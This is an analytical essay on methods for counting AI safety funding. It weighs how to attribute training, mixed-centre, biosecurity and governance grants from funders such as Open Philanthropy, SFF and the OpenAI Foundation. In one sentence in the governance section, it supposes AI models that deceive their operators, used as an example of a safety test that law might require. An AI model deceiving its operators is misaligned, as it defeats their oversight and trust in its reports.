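Arb had also received $25,000 in February 2023 to hire staff. Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — Staff Support* describes Arb as a consultancy that serves nonprofits, largely within the effective-altruism community. A coder who accepts the community heading counts $30,000 for Arb, while one who accepts only AI headings counts nothing. A coder who goes by purpose would count the $5,000 and probably mark the rest as unclear.

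Larger grants raise the same problem. Open Philanthropy gave the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre, £563,600 (about $739,000) under capacity building. It filed $1,008,127 for the second MATS cohort under risks from advanced AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*. It described the programme in almost the same words for the fourth cohort but used the community heading, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*.

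Open Philanthropy's later training grants also appear under different headings. It filed two grants under capacity building, totalling $2,321,550, for research by the winter 2024–25 MATS cohort, but it also listed $660,000 for MATS research expenses under AI. The $660,000 may be one of those two grants, so adding the figures could count it twice. The AI heading also includes a $140,382 grant for ML4Good's bootcamps. A coder who wants a consistent series for training therefore has to track recipients across headings.

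### Whether to count it

People who count these grants argue that the field can't spend research money without researchers. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) credits graduates of MATS and similar programmes with contributions to interpretability, evaluations and work on loss of control. In 2024 a team of software engineers supported by another grantee, Arcadia Impact, was designing tests of AI models for the UK's AI Security Institute. Coefficient includes field-building in the $351 million it reports for 2025, so an outsider's total that left out training would be narrower than the funder's own.

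That argument is strong for MATS and weaker for the Centre for Effective Altruism. A person who joins an effective-altruism group may end up distributing malaria nets or campaigning against cages for hens. Open Philanthropy was also funding the movement under a heading that did not mention AI, and the centre would probably have received some of this money even if nobody had worried about AI. Counting all of it would mislead a donor who wants to know how much others spend on AI safety.

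People who would count community-building grants as AI safety funding can reply that a general movement may still be an efficient way to find AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy said its capacity-building work was mainly about finding and supporting people who "are or could eventually become helpful partners, critics, and grantees". Testing whether a general movement is an efficient way to find researchers requires knowing what the participants went on to do.

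### Participant outcomes and partial counting

The published results are mostly examples and head counts. Open Philanthropy's review says that some MATS graduates "rapidly contribute to the field" and mentions one who won a best-paper award at a leading AI conference. Manifund reports that Halcyon Futures, which incubates new organisations and makes grants, has supported 200 career transitions across AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Neither source gives the share of participants who went into AI safety, so neither provides a fraction for apportioning grants.

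A useful survey would follow everyone who took part in a given year, including people who dropped out, and would report how many replied, because people who found jobs in the field are probably more likely to answer. The date matters too, because a student may take several years to reach a first job, and interest in AI has grown since many of the older grants. Some participants would have entered the field even without the programme.

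How much of the Centre for Effective Altruism's $26 million grant from 2022 counts as AI safety funding depends on the share of people it reached who went into AI safety, and that number is missing. If 20% did, a coder would count $5.2 million, compared with $13 million at 50% and $20.8 million at 80%. These percentages are illustrative, but the $15.6 million gap between the lowest and highest results is larger than the $13.2 million that McAleese counted for the whole of SFF in 2024.

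BlueDot's 2025 grant is almost the same size, but the amount counted varies much less. If between 80% and 100% of BlueDot's work concerned AI safety, the amount counted would be between $20.5 million and $25.6 million. This calculation is based on the content of the work, which is easier to observe than participants' later jobs. It also treats training more like research. Coders don't usually discount a research grant because the experiment failed, so discounting a course because some of its students chose other careers would hold training to a stricter standard.

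## Existential-risk centres, mixed funds and biosecurity

Some organisations study several dangers, so a grant to one of them pays for work on AI as well as on pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in 2024, worked on AI, biological risks and long-run strategy. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge covers AI, biology and the environment. FLI, which appeared in McAleese's table as a funder, also runs its own campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons. When an organisation like these receives general support, the grant record doesn't show how much went to each subject.

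Mixed funds are easier to classify than centres. The LTFF and SFF made separate grants to separate recipients, so a coder with enough time could sort most of them by reading about each one. A centre pools its grants in one budget for all its subjects, so a closer reading of the funder's database won't show how much was spent on each.

### All, none, a fraction or a range

Open Philanthropy recorded a $2,320,000 grant to Global Shield titled "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy". The title covers every kind of global catastrophe, but the funder filed the grant under Potential Risks from Advanced AI. A coder could count the whole grant, none of it, or a fraction such as half ($1.16 million), or report a range from zero to $2.32 million.

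Counting the full grant suits an applicant, who wants to know how much money goes to organisations that work on AI risk. But if people adding up biosecurity and nuclear funding also counted the full grant, the totals for the three causes would together include $6.96 million from a grant of only $2.32 million.

Excluding all funding to mixed organisations gives a minimum that other work does not inflate. How much this leaves out depends on how much of the field works in mixed organisations. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did almost all AI safety work, in roughly equal parts, so excluding FHI as a mixed centre would have left out about half the field.

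Guessing the fraction of a centre's grant that counts as AI safety funding produces a single figure for a table. The coder can base the guess on the centre's projects, staff, publications or budget, and these may give different fractions. A centre might have two AI researchers out of ten but spend a third of its budget on them because they need expensive computing. The fraction also goes out of date because centres change what they work on during a grant.

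A range shows the reader how much the coder doesn't know, but adding ranges can give a total too wide to be of much use. Suppose ten mixed centres each receive $1 million, and the AI share of each could be anything from 0% to 100%. Adding the minimums and the maximums gives a range of $0 to $10 million. If the ten shares are independent and every value is equally likely, the true total will fall between about $3.2 million and $6.8 million 95% of the time, because high shares at some centres offset low shares at others. The independence assumption is doubtful, though, because a coder who overestimates one centre's share probably overestimates the others too, and then the errors don't cancel.

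### Farquhar's project shares

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a copy of Farquhar's post for the Centre for Effective Altruism, includes the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. For organisations that focused only partly on AI safety, Farquhar counted a fraction, estimating the relevant proportion of their work from the distribution of their projects. He classified most projects from their websites, and grants made by FLI from their abstracts.

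This gave Farquhar totals of $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017, somewhat above the figure of about $9 million that is also attributed to him. He called the 2017 data "a very loose guess" because he didn't know how quickly new academic centres would hire.

The text doesn't list the fractions, so a reader can't replace one with a better estimate. Farquhar wanted to count money when it was spent, so he assigned 37% of FLI's 2015 research grants to 2016, 31% to 2017 and 32% to later years. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded a strategy centre through FLI, and he listed it as an FHI project, which kept the same money from appearing under both organisations. He warned that there was enough regranting in the field that he might have missed other cases.

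He also used a kind of apportionment for companies. He estimated how much time individual researchers spent on AI safety, partly by talking to some of them, and multiplied the result by roughly $300,000 per full-time researcher. He noted that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much in this model without doing ten times as much work.

Farquhar counted a fraction of the budget of centres that worked partly on AI safety and were recognised for it in the field, but nothing for a computer science department whose work on software verification might also help. He excluded people working on such topics for other reasons because the relevance and budgets of mainstream research are much harder to assess. He acknowledged that his total therefore covers only people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety.

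### Fractions of funds and fractions of staff

McAleese estimated that about two-thirds of the LTFF's grants in 2023 were related to AI safety, and he counted about $4.3 million of the $6.67 million the fund gave that year. Multiplying the share of grants by the total amount given works only if the AI grants were about as large as the others on average. If they were twice as large, they would have made up 80% of the money, or about $5.3 million.

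The AI share of the LTFF's funding also changed over time. McAleese estimated it at about half of everything the fund had given since 2017, but two-thirds for 2023 and about three-quarters for 2024. Applying the lifetime share to 2023 would have given $3.3 million in AI funding instead of $4.3 million. These sums are small, and because the LTFF listed its grants individually, a grant-by-grant count could replace the estimated share.

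The fraction of an organisation's staff who work on AI safety is harder to check. In 2025 McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. He found organisations through searches, visited their websites, and guessed that fraction for each one. His list has 3 people at CSER, 10 at FLI and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is also at Cambridge.

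A member of the Leverhulme Centre's staff replied that the 25 covered a very broad range of work on AI governance, ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of it was specifically relevant to governing transformative AI. McAleese agreed that he might have overestimated and offered to reduce the number. Cutting 25 to about 6 would reduce his non-technical list of 489 by only 4%. Counting only a quarter of a $1 million general support grant would reduce the AI total by $750,000.

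The reader expected other broad centres, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, to have the same problem. Another reader thought undercounting was the larger error, because many academics work on AI safety outside organisations that use the name. Both could be right. Counting only the fraction of staff who work on AI safety can correct the figure for a listed centre, but it can't account for people at places the coder never listed.

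Manifund also guesses how many staff work on AI, and the results depend heavily on its method. Coefficient Giving has 217 staff, including 119 who work on grants, 43 of them on AI-focused teams. Manifund adds a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff to reach 75. Longview lists 37 people, including 10 in its AI programme, but Manifund counts 18 because it assumes that around half the organisation works on AI safety. AI accounts for 27% or 49% of Longview's staff, depending on which figure is used.

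The Bulletin does not adjust some of its money figures this way. Its $100 million for Macroscopic in 2026 comes from a statement that the organisation plans to give "up to $100m in total" across focus areas that include animal welfare and "reason & democracy". The $1 billion for Coefficient Giving is an allocation to catastrophic risks, which would normally include pandemics. If a tenth of that went to biosecurity, the AI figure would fall by $100 million, more than SFF recommended in its entire 2026 main round. For Longview, by contrast, Manifund had two 2025 figures, over $60 million for AI and over $75 million for everything, and used the smaller one.

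### The Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025

For the analysis that put AI at 86% of SFF's 2025 giving, the author calculated a minimum and a maximum and took their average as the best guess. Each of the 89 recommended organisations was assigned to one or two cause areas, based only on its work in the previous two years. The minimum counted only grants to organisations that the author was highly confident worked mainly or only on AI. The maximum added the full grant to every organisation that had AI as one of its two areas, as if SFF had earmarked all of it for AI.

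| Cause area | Minimum | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28,167,000 | $30,623,950 | $29,395,475 |
| Biosecurity | $2,254,000 | $2,879,000 | $2,566,500 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $30,000 | $292,000 | $161,000 |
| Various | $1,324,000 | $2,893,950 | $2,108,975 |

The total was $34,231,950. Subtracting the four minimums leaves $2,456,950, which went to organisations with two cause areas. The AI range is exactly that wide, so every mixed organisation in the round must have had AI as one of its areas. About $625,000 of the mixed money went to organisations that combined AI with biosecurity, $262,000 to those that combined it with other catastrophic risks, and $1.57 million to the rest.

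The AI range is narrow because only 7% of the money went to mixed organisations. Taking the midpoint counts half of each mixed grant as AI funding, and there is no particular evidence for half. But the choice hardly matters here, because the midpoint would be wrong by at most $1.2 million, even if all or none of the mixed money had gone to AI.

The same method would give a wide range for a round that supported centres like FHI. If half of the $34.2 million had gone to organisations that combined AI with other work, the AI range would have been $17.1 million wide and the midpoint little more than a guess. SFF's earlier rounds were probably closer to this. The author's impression was that SFF used to spread its money more widely, including on nuclear risk and on preparing for catastrophes of any kind, and that many past recipients had since moved mainly into AI. The estimate is therefore precise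 partly because the recipients changed, and an analyst who applied the method to 2020, for example, shouldn't expect the same precision.

A narrow range reflects only uncertainty about how to divide the mixed grants. An organisation in the AI row may still not work on AI safety. According to Manifund, Tallinn's priorities include constructive uses of AI, such as healthcare technology and help for human intelligence, as well as restrictions on dangerous systems. The author said it would be extremely surprising if corrections moved any part of the breakdown by more than a few per cent, but was referring to how organisations were sorted into cause areas.

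The share will need a new estimate for 2026 because SFF has added three themed rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. SFF expects to publish the recommendations in November 2026. The Bulletin's $64 million covers only the main round, so a coder who later replaces it with SFF's annual total could add $6 million to $12 million that has little to do with AI safety.

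### Three kinds of biosecurity grant

Biosecurity was the second-largest named cause in SFF's 2025 round, and it is where the overlap with AI safety is growing fastest. Grants for general pandemic preparedness pay for defences against any outbreak. One is Open Philanthropy's $450,000 grant for Brown University's Pandemic Center, filed under Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness. AI does not appear in its entry, and a coder would need a very loose version of the purpose rule to count it as AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes similar work on affordable respirators, ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms, and rules for research that people could misuse.

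Other grants pay for defence against attacks that AI might make easier. The clearest example is the OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent engineered pandemics. SecureBio will use the money to detect new pathogens faster by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, without deciding in advance which organisms to look for. It plans to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three, and to take nasal swabs in three more cities. It argues that the work is urgent because AI models now outscore every expert it has tested in the expert's own field, and because their biology abilities could soon cause real damage, as their hacking abilities already have.

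Grants in the remaining group fund tests of AI models' biological knowledge. The AI Safety Fund supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test has 322 questions, some with original photographs and microscope images, and measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot a virus experiment. The Forum, an industry body, also reports a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and a laboratory study that it funds with the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio. In that study, novices attempt a multi-step procedure, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The Forum does not say how much funding any of these projects received.

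A fourth grant makes it harder to separate preparedness from defence against AI. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $3.43 million for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, which also used sequencing to look for new pathogens, and filed the grant under biosecurity.

| Grant | Amount | Label | Purpose | Strict activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown University, Pandemic Center | $450,000 | No | No | No |
| SecureBio, Nucleic Acid Observatory | $3,430,000 | No | Unclear | No |
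| SecureBio, detection (OpenAI Foundation) | $17,200,000 | Yes, if AI resilience counts | Yes | No |
| SecureBio, Virology Capabilities Test | not published | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The all-harms rule gives the same answers as the purpose rule for these four. The purpose rule separates the two detection grants even though they pay for much the same work, which its critics will see as a good reason to reject it. Wastewater sequencing would help against a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident even in a world without advanced AI. Supporters of the rule can reply that the OpenAI Foundation's grant grew out of conversations that began in May 2025, when someone at OpenAI was considering how to prepare for models that could help attackers start pandemics. Without that worry, the money would probably have gone elsewhere or not been granted.

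I find no good way to split the detection grant. It can't be divided by projects or staff because every sequencing run serves both purposes. A coder would have to estimate what share of future pandemic risk comes from AI, and two careful people's estimates could differ by a factor of ten.

SecureBio's AI team, which tests models, has separate leadership and budgets from its detection team, and SecureBio may spend the OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant only on detection. The restriction is meant to protect the independence of the model tests, since the Foundation owns a large stake in a company whose models SecureBio evaluates. It also means the coder can record that none of the grant paid for model testing, without having to estimate a split.

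Grant records omit some model testing because AI companies usually pay for the tests they request, and those payments are fees for a service. OpenAI, for example, covered SecureBio's costs for assessing GPT-5.5. That payment won't appear in a list of grants, but the AI Safety Fund's support for a similar test will.

Biosecurity funding can also include AI safety work. A 2026 call for biosecurity proposals from Coefficient Giving included technical safeguards where AI and biology meet, such as the screening of DNA orders and classifiers that detect misuse. Many coders would count a classifier that stops a chatbot from answering dangerous questions as AI safety. As with Packard's dialogues, a search limited to AI headings would miss a grant for such a classifier, while adding the whole biosecurity fund would also bring in grants for respirators.

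Governments and companies are now putting larger sums into the overlap between AI and biosecurity. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the UK is putting £100 million into a new laboratory, and that the two companies will add up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. Counting the full £300 million means accepting the companies' own valuation for up to two-thirds of it. Credits cost a company less to provide than their list price, and the laboratory may not use them all. Manifund faced a similar question over Nvidia's promise of computing "valued at $250 million" for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, and left it out of its tables.

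### The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation groups biosecurity and model safety under one heading, along with research on young people and work on cyber threats. The cyber work focuses particularly on organisations that can't afford strong defences.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, gives a reason for combining the four areas. OpenAI's early team thought that making AI benefit society depended mainly on technical alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what people intend. He still considers alignment critical but now sees it as one part of the problem, and compares the rest to the fire codes and testing bodies that made electricity safe. On this view, a funding total that counted only model safety would leave out other work needed to make AI benefit society.

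That is a reasonable case for the programme, but not all of it has to count as AI safety funding. Model safety passes every rule. Bio-resilience passes the purpose rule, with the difficulties already described. Much of cyber-resilience probably does too, depending on whether an attack on infrastructure could be large enough to count as catastrophic. The research on young people passes only the all-harms rule and, because of the heading, the label rule.

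Knowing how the money is divided among the four areas would settle most of the practical question, but the Foundation hasn't published the list of grants it promised in June. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 includes all four areas. As an illustration, if each area received an equal amount, model safety would get $62.5 million and the three areas other than young people would get $187.5 million. The SecureBio grant, which SecureBio announced itself, is probably part of the $130 million that the Foundation was finalising in June. If so, it makes up about 13% of that amount.

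The Foundation has been more open about its other programmes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) named several of the projects receiving more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Two weeks later, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named all 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million from the People-First AI Fund. That fund supports community services, arts and local journalism as they explore uses of AI, so a coder who searches programme names for "AI" will find $50 million that has almost nothing to do with safety. On 1 October, by contrast, the AI resilience link on the Foundation's home page still led to Zaremba's essay from June.

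Even with a published list, the total would depend on whether grants are counted when they are announced, approved or paid. Manifund cites a report that by late September the Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. A count based on commitments would therefore be about four times as large as one based on payments.

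OpenAI the company makes grants in the same areas as the Foundation, so its grants are easy to miscount as the Foundation's. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) commits $5 million of company money to research on people aged 13 to 17, a subject that matches the Foundation's fourth area. The company has also given money to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, for work on the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. Scientific American could not establish how much the nonprofit received, only that OpenAI had committed $1 million to the whole group of grants.

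### Climate aid and health-security budgets

Governments have been dividing mixed funding for much longer than AI safety funders have. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks aid donors to score each project against climate goals using the Rio markers. A project scores 2 if the climate goal is its principal objective, meaning the donor wouldn't have funded it without that goal. It scores 1 if the goal is significant but not the main reason for the project, and 0 if the project doesn't target it.

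The OECD designed the scores to describe the purpose of a whole project, and they don't measure how much of its budget went to climate. Donors still use them to report sums of money, and each chooses what percentage of a project's budget to count. The European Union counts 100% of a project that scores 2 and 40% of one that scores 1, while some other donors count 50% for a score of 1. A $10 million project that scores 1 can add $4 million or $5 million to the climate total, or the full $10 million if someone adds up undiscounted budgets.

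Donors also score their own projects, and checks of the scores have found considerable over-counting. Axel Michaelowa and Katharina Michaelowa, in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2011), recoded aid projects from their descriptions and concluded that donors had marked many as climate-related without good reason. They linked this to domestic politics, since governments gain from looking generous on climate. The aid charity CARE, in *Climate Adaptation Finance: Fact or Fiction?* (2021), examined 112 projects and judged that donors had overstated funding for adapting to climate change by 42%. CARE campaigns for more of this funding, and its reviewers had to make judgement calls, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

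AI safety funders have a weaker version of the same incentive. A foundation that wants to look serious about AI risk benefits from a broad definition of AI safety, as does a company that wants credit for protecting the public. But most counts of AI safety funding come from outsiders such as Farquhar, McAleese and Manifund, who have less reason to make any particular funder look good. They are more likely to err by counting a fund's whole total because it publishes no breakdown.

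Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security have published analyses of US health-security budgets that sort federal programmes into categories, without assigning percentages to mixed programmes. Their older tallies separated programmes devoted only to biodefence from those that also served other purposes, such as general public health. Most of the money was in the mixed group. A reader who wanted a strict figure could use the biodefence-only total, and one who wanted to know the resources available in an attack could add the two totals together.

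The two systems would treat SecureBio's detection grants differently. Under the Rio test, the OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million would probably score 2 for AI risk and count in full, while Open Philanthropy's $3.43 million might score 1 or 0, because the score depends on the donor's reasons. A health-security analyst would put both grants in a category for biological defences that also protect against AI-assisted attacks, and publish the combined $20.63 million as a separate line. Readers could then include that line in an AI safety total or leave it out, without guessing what fraction to count.

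## AI governance and policy grants

Governance grants pay for work on how governments and companies should handle AI. Open Philanthropy defined AI governance broadly, as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect how AI turns out for society. It funded research into which rules would be good and efforts to get governments and companies to adopt them.

### What the money buys

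Until January 2026, Coefficient Giving had an open call for governance projects. Its *Request for Proposals* lists six subjects. One is technical governance, which means building tools that policymakers would need, such as tests for dangerous abilities, ways of tracking computing power, and security for model weights (the files that hold a trained model). Another is policy development, which means working out a proposal in enough detail for officials to debate it. The rest are AI companies' own safety policies, international agreements, law, and analysis of how a catastrophe might happen. The call excluded governance work unless it was likely to have a major bearing on global catastrophic risk, which would rule out most work on bias and civil rights.

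Applicants could ask for money for research, training, general support or other work, such as a database of AI incidents. Training can mean preparing people for government jobs. Good Ventures supports the Horizon fellowship, which places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks. Other funders support the same kinds of work. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation's grantees include the Institute for Law & AI's European team and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and the GTR fund supports work on international agreements and ways to verify them. Jaan Tallinn's priorities at SFF include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and certification of data centres.

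Most governance grants are small. Coefficient typically gives a new grantee $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, but its first grant to CSET, the Georgetown think tank, averaged $11 million a year. Including CSET can therefore change an annual total more than including dozens of smaller grants.

### The CSET grants

Open Philanthropy gave CSET $101.92 million in three grants. The first, in January 2019, was $55 million over five years to launch the centre. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* page lists three goals: to assess technology developments in countries that interest US policymakers, to write reports and briefings with practical options, and to train people for policy jobs. None of the goals mentions a particular law or a technical safety problem.

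Open Philanthropy connected these goals to catastrophic risk through an argument it shared with Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Danzig thought national-security officials focused too much on having better technology than their rivals, which does nothing to prevent accidents. Open Philanthropy feared that pursuing only superiority could make AI accidents and arms races much worse. It hoped that officials with better advice would take those dangers seriously.

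Open Philanthropy also worried that the advice might be premature because so little was known about advanced AI, and that drawing attention to the subject might bring regulation too early and do harm. It said it would need to reconsider its support if CSET's first director, the former intelligence research chief Jason Matheny, left. He later left, and Dewey Murdick was the director by the time Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, published *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*.

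Open Philanthropy made two more grants to the centre in 2021, and the smaller one is easy to miss. Good Ventures records $8 million in January, when Matheny was still the director, and Open Philanthropy records $38.92 million over three years in August. According to both entries, the money was particularly for CSET's work on security and AI. Counting only the larger grant would leave out 17% of the year's money for CSET. A coder who used The Hoya's figure of $42 million for the August grant would overstate it by about $3 million.

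The next table compares these grants with other large AI grants Open Philanthropy made in the same years. The comparison grants for 2019 are $2,652,500 to the research institute MIRI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page, and about $2,325,000 for Open Philanthropy's fellowships for doctoral students. The comparison grant for 2021 is $11 million to CHAI over five years.

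| Year | CSET, $ million | Other large AI grants, $ million | Sum, $ million | CSET's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 | 92% |
| 2021 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 57.9 | 81% |

CSET's shares are upper limits because the totals leave out Open Philanthropy's smaller AI grants. Even if those grants came to $20 million a year, CSET would still account for 69% of the 2019 total and 60% of the 2021 total. Excluding CSET would make Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, look like a small funder in 2019.

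The choice of year can have the same effect. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the CSET grant was the largest AI recommendation of 2019, but that Open Philanthropy had included it in its review of 2018. The annual reviews and the database therefore put the $55 million grant in different years.

Spreading each grant over the years it was meant to cover gives a flatter series. The first grant would then add $11 million to 2019 and another $11 million to 2021. The 2021 total would also include about $5.4 million from the August grant, for the last five months of the year, and some or all of January's $8 million, whose term isn't in the record. That makes $16.4 million to $24.4 million for 2021, at most about half of the total when grants are counted by award date.

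### Whether governance belongs in the total

One argument for counting governance grants is that technical research supplies safety methods and governance gets people to use them, so a total that includes only the research leaves out part of what it takes to reduce the risk. Suppose a researcher finds a reliable test for models that deceive their operators. One company might adopt it while its competitors skip it because it delays their products. A law could require all of them to use it, and an international agreement could extend the requirement abroad if inspectors could verify compliance.

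Open Philanthropy used the Nunn-Lugar programme only as a historical example of how governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. The programme helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter and his co-authors presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation later that year. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Because it is a single success picked with hindsight, it doesn't show how often policy grants succeed.

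Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on worst-case risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, companies' safety policies, export controls on chips and some technical work. Most of these are policies. However, he was assessing a field he had funded, and his examples are steps that might reduce risk rather than measured reductions.

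One reason to list governance grants separately is that think tanks produce briefings, proposals and trained officials, while laboratories produce methods and findings. A donor who knows only that $100 million went to AI safety can't tell whether interpretability is well funded, because $80 million of it may have gone to policy institutes.

Governance grants are also unusually likely to do harm if the funder's judgment is wrong. Open Philanthropy called this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would be good or bad. Its example was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by shifting development to states with lower safety standards. Sign uncertainty can greatly reduce a grant's expected value. Open Philanthropy describes a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40%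 chance of producing 100 units of benefit, for an expected benefit of 40 units. If the 40% chance is replaced by a 30% chance of gaining 100 units and a 10% chance of losing 100, the expected benefit falls to 20 units.

Technical research has this problem too, since some people think that interpretability research speeds up AI development. But some critics of a policy grant accept the grantee's account of the risk and still oppose the law the grantee recommends. Funders act as though policy money needs special care. Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures would give away any equity from their investments in AI companies, so that they would have no financial interest in companies their policy grants might affect. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from political parties active in AI policy.

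Publishing a separate subtotal for governance is better than leaving it out altogether, because donors can then include or ignore the policy money depending on whether they care about catastrophic risk or about research. The subtotal is hard to calculate because some grants cover both research and policy. For example, Open Philanthropy's list of grants motivated at least partly by governance includes organisations that do several kinds of work, so adding up the list would overstate governance funding.

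### How existing counts treat it

Published counts rarely separate policy from technical work, and some don't make clear whether they include policy at all. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese lists CSET, Epoch and the Centre for the Governance of AI as places to work on "non-technical AI safety", but he doesn't say whether his totals include the CSET grants. He put Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving since 2017 at about $336 million. The three CSET grants make up 30% of that figure if it includes them, and would raise it to $438 million if it doesn't.

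McAleese also reports an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which used Open Philanthropy's database, that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. That is less than the CSET grant alone, so 80,000 Hours must have left out the grant, counted only part of it or assigned it to another year.

Coefficient Giving says its totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 cover its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", a phrase that doesn't mention governance. Yet the same post reports that Coefficient has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. It also lists Epoch, whose $68 million renewal Muehlhauser helped to recommend, among its growing grantees. The phrase may be loose shorthand for the whole AI portfolio, or the totals may leave out policy.

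Manifund's figure for 2025 is $58 million higher than Coefficient's, even though Manifund uses only published grants. The gap could come from governance grants, if Coefficient left them out and Manifund included them, or from grants in the GCR Opportunities Fund that have nothing to do with AI. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without a list of the grants behind the $351 million.

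*New roles on my team*, an Open Philanthropy recruiting post, describes a technical safety team that recommended roughly $25 million in a year and a separate governance and policy team under Muehlhauser. The public database listed CSET, MIRI and the doctoral fellowships together under Potential Risks from Advanced AI, so a coder who relies on labels gets a single sum. Separating it requires classifying each grant, as a reader did for the 2024 grants by marking each one "policy" or "non-policy". McAleese similarly estimated technical and non-technical staff separately.

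Even a careful coder will miss policy grants from other donors. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, so Muehlhauser's team recommended those projects to other funders. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for this work and that good projects were scarcer than money. A commenter estimated that Good Ventures still accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this wasn't true of his own team, and the commenter accepted that the share might be much lower for governance. The call for governance projects also said that funding might come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists. A database that generally omits these donors' grants will therefore understate governance funding more than research funding,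 and no one has published a figure for the difference.

### Competition with China

CSET's work on foreign technology makes it harder to claim that all of its funding was for safety. Its founding lead analyst, William Hannas, had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology. The Hoya reported that CSET's first 120 or so reports covered subjects including military AI and robotics patents, and that the new money would support work on biotechnology and intelligence. An official could use a report on Chinese robotics patents to argue for faster American development, the single-minded race that Open Philanthropy wanted to discourage.

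The Hewlett Foundation describes the centre quite differently. Its *Georgetown University* page records $2 million in 2019 for CSET's CyberAI programme, which studies how AI changes cyberattacks and defences against them, including the risk of accidents in cyber operations. In 2022 the foundation gave another $3 million and added "geostrategic competition centered around cyber and AI" to the description. The description of a $275,000 grant in 2024 mentions the future of work, military uses and biotechnology, along with both competition and international cooperation. CSET may have been doing much the same things for both funders, but it looks like a technology-security centre in Hewlett's records and a catastrophic-risk centre in the other funder's.

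Reading the reports themselves won't always settle whether a grant counts as AI safety funding, because people with different aims can use the same report. A report on semiconductor supply chains, for example, can serve both supporters and critics of export controls. Muehlhauser counts controls on chips as progress on worst-case risks, and Open Philanthropy listed analyses of semiconductor supply chains among the work that had probably improved the odds of a good outcome. Chips are hard to make and easier to track than software, so a government that controls their sale gains some influence over who can build the most powerful systems. But many supporters of the controls mainly want the United States to stay ahead of China, and critics think the controls feed an arms race.

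A coder could try to count only the safety part of CSET's work. If half of it qualified, the 2019 figure would be $27.5 million and the 2021 figure $23.5 million. But sorting reports by subject wouldn't show how much qualifies, since a study of Chinese chipmaking might or might not be safety work. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for its grants are better evidence than the reports' subjects, and they support counting those grants in full under the purpose rule. They aren't evidence of how to count Hewlett's grants.

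Work on cooperation with China is easier to code. Astralis funds AI safety and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and a coder using the purpose rule can see, without a theory about arms races, how that might reduce catastrophic risk.

### Political donations

Some donors pay for campaigns rather than analysis. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Manifund expects Schmidt Sciences to give the same amount to AI safety in all of 2026. Neither of the main annual tables includes Anthropic's donation. McAleese's ends with 2024, and Manifund's Bulletin doesn't mention the donation or the group.

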